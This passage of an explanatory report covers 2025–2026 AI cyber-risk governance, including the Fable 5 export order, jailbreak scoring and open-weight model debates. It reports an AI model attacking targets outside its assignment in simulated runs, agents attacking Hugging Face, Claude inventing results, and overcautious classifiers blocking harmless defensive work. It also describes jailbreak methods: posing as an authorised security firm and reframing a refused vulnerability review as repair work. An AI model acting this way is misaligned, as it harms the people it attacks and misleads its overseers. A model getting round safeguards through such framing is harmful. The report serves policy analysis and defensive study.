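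Anthropic had provided much less evidence for an earlier warning. In November 2025, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. It said that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The attackers had got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm conducting authorised tests. Anthropic also admitted that Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work.

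Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses or malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Without them, outsiders could not investigate the campaign or check how much of the work Claude had done. Critics also pointed out that the attackers had mostly used ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic could have released technical traces while keeping victims' names private, as companies often do.

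The evidence for Mythos Preview is considerably better. AISI tested the model, Mozilla shipped the fixes, and maintainers confirmed flaws that anyone can now look up. The remaining doubts are mainly about the thousands of findings that nobody outside the project can examine yet, and how serious they are.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI was already treating its models as a serious cyber danger before Mythos Preview appeared. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" cyber rating, and called the rating a precaution in the model's system card. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to vetted experts, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports. It sold GPT-5.5 to the public that month with added safeguards.

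On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" cyber rating. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model qualifies for this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. Later that month AISI reported on an early version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results concern the model's tendency to attack without being asked, which is a different danger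 from helping a criminal who requests an attack.

Anthropic also moved towards selling its models more widely while restricting particular uses. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, through a programme that now includes the members of Project Glasswing. In April, the two companies had disagreed about whether existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. By autumn, both were selling very capable models to the public and reserving the most dangerous functions for vetted users.

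That agreement only weakly confirms Anthropic's original claim. OpenAI has the same reasons to advertise a powerful model, and vetting customers protects it from blame if someone misuses one. Suppose a developer would restrict a dangerous model 90% of the time and a less dangerous one 60% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that estimate only to 60% after the first restriction. A second developer's restriction on a similar model would raise it to 69% if the two decided independently, and to a lower figure if one copied the other.

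OpenAI's February rating shows that the company was not simply copying Project Glasswing. But OpenAI rated its own models by its own definition, and Astra is a later model than Mythos Preview. Testing the models on the same defended networks, with the same tools and budget, would be more informative. Booz Allen's index came close to that, but it did not include Astra.

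## The US export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general sale, Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public and limited Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing members. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

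The department used export controls, which require a government licence before a technology may reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of such controls on a particular frontier model. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards.

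### From the release to the order

Anthropic had said at the launch that people would find some jailbreaks. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

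Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify security flaws in code that it had at first refused to examine, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

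On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the licence requirement, which covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

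Amazon's role puzzled many people. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied much of its computing power and sold access to Claude through its cloud service, but it also develops competing models. The shutdown might therefore benefit Amazon as a competitor, but Amazon would lose money as an investor and reseller. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls. His reported remark about all leading models is some evidence against a plan to hurt Anthropic, but the report comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may want to present the company favourably. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private.

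### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", gave the administration's side on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand.

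Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the letter contained no detailed explanation of the security concern. Much of the other information comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic needed a licence for all foreign nationals | Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published | Documented |
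| Jassy told Bessent about the bypass | Two people familiar with Amazon | Unnamed sources |
| Officials spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An administration official | Unnamed source |
| The government called at 1 p.m. and allowed 90 minutes | An Anthropic source | Unnamed source |
| Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Sacks | One party's word |
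| The government gave only verbal evidence | Anthropic | One party's word |
| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | A person familiar with the matter, quoted by Semafor | Unnamed source |

The two accounts can mostly both be true, although Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that they cannot. Amodei could have turned down the demand and also had too little time and evidence to judge it. If the call came at 1 p.m., the deadline passed at 2:30 and Anthropic kept Fable 5 running for about seven more hours, which amounts to refusing to withdraw it. Whether Anthropic refused to fix the bypass is less clear, because the repair that eventually satisfied the government required training a new filter, which the company could hardly have done in 90 minutes.

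The accounts conflict over when the talks began. The official described hours of discussion early on Friday, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came without any earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. Emails or call records could settle this, but neither account included any.

Despite its complaint about evidence, Anthropic had by Friday evening read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, so it knew roughly what Amazon had found. But it did not have a written explanation of why the government considered the finding dangerous.

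Officials may have had other reasons for the order. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when asked. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any links to China.

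Semafor's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass. Requiring a licence for foreign users makes more sense as a response to foreign access than to a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, which Americans could exploit too. Some observers saw the order as revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this. Michael Froman lists these explanations in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* and doubts anyone will ever know which was decisive.

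### What the bypass gave an attacker

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review it. She created the Pentagon's first programme to reward people for finding security flaws and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Her company helps organisations manage vulnerability reports.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work, the model did it. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

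A repair can reveal where the flaw was, so an attacker could learn from it too. But Moussouris considers finding, fixing and testing flaws the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders, and thinks every capable model has to be able to do it. She concluded that the report should never have led to export controls.

According to Anthropic, in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such a "proof of concept" to confirm that a flaw is real, but criminals can use it as a starting point. Anthropic therefore gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

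If those results are right, what Amazon demonstrated added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the results, but anyone who has the report can easily check them, and they have some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The administration published no technical finding with its order.

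Officials did not really dispute these comparisons. One told Axios that officials did not see other models as national security threats because those models did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. Sacks argued that a bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Unlike Anthropic, which was judging the answers that had got through the filter, both were judging the model behind it.

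A direct test would be to try the same method on a task that only Mythos 5 can do, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack. If Fable 5 helped with that, the officials would be right, even if the original demonstration was ordinary. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability specific to Mythos. Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that Fable 5 could not search the entire Linux kernel for flaws on request, and that Amazon did not claim it could. He said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a proof of concept into an autonomous attack. Anthropic has a much stronger case on the public evidence, though Amazon's full report might change that.

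Sacks still had a point about consistency. Anthropic had warned for two months that models of this class were too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards, and an official who believed the warning had good reason to worry about any weakness in those safeguards. But Anthropic ran Fable 5 on servers it controlled, kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and could withdraw the model at any time. Waiting a few days for tests would therefore have been much less risky than with an open-weight model.

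Stamos also organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed it by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June, including security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report, so their signatures add little to her own judgement of it. Their agreement counts for more on what other models can do, which they know from their daily work. An unnamed source told Axios that administration officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can reproduce the exploit.

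### Why a cautious filter has more bypasses

Fable 5's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous requests, which could come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so that a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so wide that security professionals joked about it on launch day.

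As an invented example, suppose that companies A and B block the same 20 kinds of harmful request, and B also blocks 180 harmless kinds as a safety margin. Testers then find ways past 5% of what each company blocks. At A they find one bypass, which is harmful. At B they find ten, of which nine produce harmless answers. B's filter looks ten times leakier, although each company let through one harmful kind of request.

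A government that recalls models over any bypass would therefore push companies to block less. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases, since every known safeguard can be bypassed.

The weakness in Anthropic's defence is that the developer decides where the margin ends. Anthropic described Amazon's finding as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. But in explaining its filter, the company lists finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which is one step closer to harm than the margin. By that scheme, the bypass went slightly past the margin, though it came nowhere near a chain of exploits.

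### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

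Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text of the order. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to citizens of every country and did not say which use he had in mind. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. This makes sense for a blueprint or source code, but a Fable 5 user only receives answers to questions and never sees the model's weights. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The order's legal basis is therefore strongest for foreign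 employees who work directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary customers.

The government's best reply is that access may give away the technology through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though engineers can, with considerable effort, reconstruct source code from it. According to the Harvard essay, there is no reason to treat a model's answers more strictly.

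Other lawyers were blunter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for the order. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the conservative course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. That fairly describes the purpose of emergency powers, but it assumes that somebody will judge the merits later, and the letter provided no procedure for that. A company called Legion Legaltech did challenge the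 order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

### The executive order of 2 June and the request to OpenAI

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a less strict procedure. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the agencies would also set the threshold above which a system counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

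An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). Trump called off its signing on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The final text expressly rules out any licensing or permit requirement for AI models.

Fable 5 came out a week after the signing, before the agencies had time to set a threshold. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would still have to go through the administration. This was in effect an informal covered-model test, with no published score and backed by a licence requirement. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that such directives make the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

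If the tests were published, adversaries could learn which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to get the desired score. But keeping the tests classified prevents outsiders from checking whether the agencies treat all companies alike.

By the end of June, the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

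The request weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic, since they also restricted its main competitor. They still treated the two companies unequally. OpenAI received a request before its launch and could plan for it, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after its model had reached the public. OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that it thought the limit was justified, because it had just seen what the government could do to a company that argued.

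### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were at an impasse by 16 June. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no known technique can achieve this.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the public model, Fable 5, but returned first, presumably because officials could approve its users one by one. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June.

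His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for government research. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for restoring it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

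Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks other methods. Anthropic added that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the order.

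The new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the fix took almost no capability away from attackers.

The change affected ordinary users because the classifier now flags more harmless coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the specific method, but the rest of her prediction was correct. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that the change is hardest on organisations that need the most help and will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms.

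### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had argued about whether the bypass was serious without agreeing on what "serious" meant. When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, two about what the attacker gains and two about how quickly the jailbreak could cause harm. The table applies these criteria to the Amazon bypass.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon bypass |
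|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than with existing tools, including weaker models | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, since it produced vulnerability findings and one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | Mixed, with a simple request but several manual steps afterwards |
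| Discoverability | Anyone can easily obtain the technique | High, since the wording was ordinary and soon appeared in the press |

The result depends on how the assessor combines the scores, and the June proposal included no rule for combining them. Suppose an assessor gives the bypass 1, 3, 6 and 9 out of 10. The average is 4.75, which sounds moderately serious. Multiplying the scores as fractions gives 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is negligible. Multiplication seems more sensible, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new is harmless even if everyone knows it.

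Officials could also object that the first criterion measures the gain against widely available tools, including other AI models, so the baseline rises with each stronger release. New York's RAISE Act avoids this problem for dangerous information. A low score also would not have answered the officials' worry that the same method might unlock Mythos's most dangerous abilities. To find out whether it could, testers would have to measure the most harmful thing a jailbreak can unlock, not only what its discoverers tried.

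On 30 June, Anthropic was still drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and expected to publish more details soon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the group also wanted a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. In mid-July, Spencer Fane described the scale as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

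Anthropic also opened a channel for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order had called for. Axios expected it to sort reports of jailbreaks as well. If it does, the government could use it to apply a common scale to jailbreaks before another letter is sent.

Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. The proposal does not specify at what score a government should be able to withdraw a model.

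## Open-weight models and the proposals to restrict Chinese ones

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off within hours. The following month, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published it for anyone to download, so no government could have switched it off in the same way. K3 came close to the best American models on many tests, and officials in Washington began discussing restrictions on Chinese models.

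The debate that followed mixed up two claims. One is that publishing the weights of a very capable model is dangerous, whoever does it. The other is that models from China are dangerous, whether or not their weights are public. Either concern can arise without the other, as with an American open-weight model or a secret model built for the Chinese army.

### Why nobody can take back a published model

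A company that runs a model on its own servers can check requests and answers with classifiers, ban customers and fix a weakness after someone finds it. It loses these controls over downloaded copies, which keep only the trained refusals, and users can remove those cheaply. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks.

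The size of the largest models offers a little protection against misuse. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each. Holding them in memory takes about 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A home computer can't do this, but a criminal group could rent a server that can. Developers also often publish smaller models with similar abilities within a year or so.

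The best-known answer to these worries in 2024 was the marginal-risk argument of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They saw little added risk at the time from models that search for software flaws, but considerable risk from models that generate fake sexual images. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach that July in a report required by President Biden's executive order. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

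Both judgements were about the models of 2024, which could not take over a simulated company network. The method still applies, but assessors must repeat the comparison with current models.

### How a lag of a few months supports both sides

The comparison depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months overall, and UK AISI puts it at four to seven months for cyber abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the overall performance of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and the cyber performance of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

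AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can manage was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can manage tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones.

Supporters of open weights can argue from these figures that a published model rarely creates a new danger. A closed model had the same ability months earlier, so defenders have had time to prepare and a ban would prevent little.

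Opponents can reply that the safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public for only a few months, until anyone can download a model with the same ability and no safeguards. That leaves little time to repair software. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May still had no known patch in November.

The two sides use different baselines. In the earlier invented example, a new model raised criminals' success rate from 1% to 2% and the expected loss from $50 million to $100 million a year. If a company sells this model with safeguards that eliminate nine-tenths of the increase, the success rate is 1.1% and the expected loss is $55 million a year. If another developer then publishes an equally capable model without effective safeguards, the expected loss rises to $100 million a year.

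The open model adds $45 million compared with what criminals can actually get from the closed model, though it adds nothing compared with everything the closed model is capable of. The first comparison is the relevant one for public safety, but it requires an estimate of how well the closed model's safeguards work. If jailbreaks are easy to find, the open model adds much less.

### Kimi K3 and the measures Washington considered

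Moonshot released K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that it was the largest open-weight model so far. K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some coding tests and cost far less to use.

Within days, Axios reported that parts of the administration wanted to revive earlier efforts to keep out foreign open-weight models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the measures that officials floated:

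- using export controls to restrict what American companies could obtain from Chinese developers
- declaring a national emergency and restricting commercial transactions that involve Chinese models
- banning the models from government systems
- sending companies warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators
- requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models
- putting informal pressure on companies, for example through hostile congressional hearings

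Officials also considered sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, a White House official denied that anyone had seriously discussed a blanket ban and called the reports "baseless speculation". TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported that no such ban was in force by 28 July and that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures the day before.

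Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter on 29 July that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). Airbnb's chatbot used Alibaba's Qwen, for example, and the coding tool Cursor, which defence contractors used, had built an agent on Kimi. Cotton said that Chinese models might contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that somebody could trigger later, and that audits provided little assurance. He wanted to bar all federal contractors from using the models, extending a Pentagon ban that already covered DeepSeek.

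Cotton cited no case of a backdoor in a Chinese model. But his concern is more plausible than the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, because a foreign intelligence service is the kind of adversary Congress had in mind when it wrote the supply-chain laws. A rule for contractors would be much narrower than a ban on all use. It would do nothing about criminals who download the weights, because Cotton was worried about risks to the people who rely on a model rather than to the people its users might attack.

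Publishing the weights reduces one of the usual concerns about Chinese technology. A company that uses a Chinese developer's app may send its data to China, but a company that runs the downloaded model on its own machines can keep its data in-house.

### The industry letter and the commercial interests behind it

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the most notable company that had not signed.

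The signatories acknowledged that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use, that many outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also wanted policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. The letter mostly answers the claim that open weights are dangerous and never mentions China, although talk of a ban on Chinese models had prompted it.

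Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump and other officials to ask for targeted safeguards instead of the proposed ban. Suhail Doshi, the founder of Particle, told The Next Web that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and force the rest to buy from Anthropic.

Writing for Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would be pointless because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called instead for keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

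His greatest fear was that an authoritarian state would gain permanent military superiority or use AI to repress its own people. He pointed out that open weights are irrelevant to that danger. On misuse, he rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence could take years.

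As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed, a company's source of revenue often predicts its position.

| Company | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed restrictions on open weights | More models create more demand for its chips |
| Replit, a coding platform | Opposed a ban on Chinese models | Cheap models lower its costs |
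| OpenAI | Signed the letter but wanted action on distillation | Sells mostly closed models, but also wants to limit government control over releases |
| Anthropic | Opposed a ban but wanted chip controls, action on distillation and compulsory tests | Sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones |

In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) was "not buying" the companies' high-minded arguments and thought they all had business reasons to oppose a ban. White House adviser David Sacks suspected that closed-model companies had business reasons to favor restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), he warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

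Amodei is right that criminals would ignore a ban on business use, whether or not Anthropic would profit from one. His argument also went against Anthropic's immediate interest, since the ban would have removed cheap competitors, though he made it only after several days of public pressure. His chip and distillation proposals would both slow those competitors, so they need more independent support.

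That month's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave some support to Nvidia's argument about defenders. When Hugging Face asked a closed American model to analyse the attack logs, the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as attempted hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. A vetted-access programme could have solved the same problem, but only if Hugging Face had joined it before the attack.

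Attackers have used open models too. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Neither incident shows which side gains more overall.

### The distillation accusations

Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 and had trained K3 on banned Nvidia servers. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used. It denied that K3's performance came from distillation and attributed the improvement to original changes in the model's architecture.

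The Fable 5 accusation is doubtful because Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of access to the model before releasing K3 on 16 July. The public could use Fable 5 for about three days in June before the export order, and again from 1 July. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Just Security, concluded that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. He was addressing only Fable 5, and Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models over a longer period.

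In September, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its models linked to suspected distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract the reasoning its models do before they answer, which it hides from users. VOA reports that OpenAI linked only part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot.

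If the 200 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, a figure assumed here for illustration, they would total 200 billion tokens. That is about 1.3% of the 15.6 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, too few to replace a model's original training. But it would be a very large supply for the later stage, in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows updates to existing models.

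The public evidence consists mostly of the companies' own statements. Anthropic can see suspicious accounts, but it has to infer who controls them and cannot tell from its logs what anyone did with the answers. A Reuters article carried by The Business Times cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that anti-distillation measures had slowed the company and that it had switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. This contradicts the impression Moonshot gave in July, but it comes from one unnamed source. An auditor with access to both Anthropic's logs and Moonshot's training data could settle the matter.

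Even if the accusations are true, K3 is no more dangerous to the public than a model with the same abilities that Moonshot had developed honestly. The accusations matter for fairness and for how quickly Chinese companies can catch up. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer considers Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Just Security argues that a company with such a complaint should take it to the International Trade Commission instead of relying on national security powers. The commission can block infringing imports after hearing evidence.

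### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, NIST's CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models did.

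Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Critics could object that the department was promoting American products as well as testing foreign ones. CAISI also used private tests, which outsiders could not repeat. According to TechRepublic, the findings apply to the tested versions of DeepSeek, not to every Chinese or open-weight model. GLM-5.2, for example, later appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

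The hijacking and jailbreak results also don't show that a model gives attackers much help. A model that outsiders can easily hijack endangers the company that uses it, but that company can choose a different model. Resistance to jailbreaks matters less for open weights, since attackers who run the model themselves can remove its refusals. In 2025 the department complained that Chinese models were weak, while in 2026 officials worried that K3 was strong.

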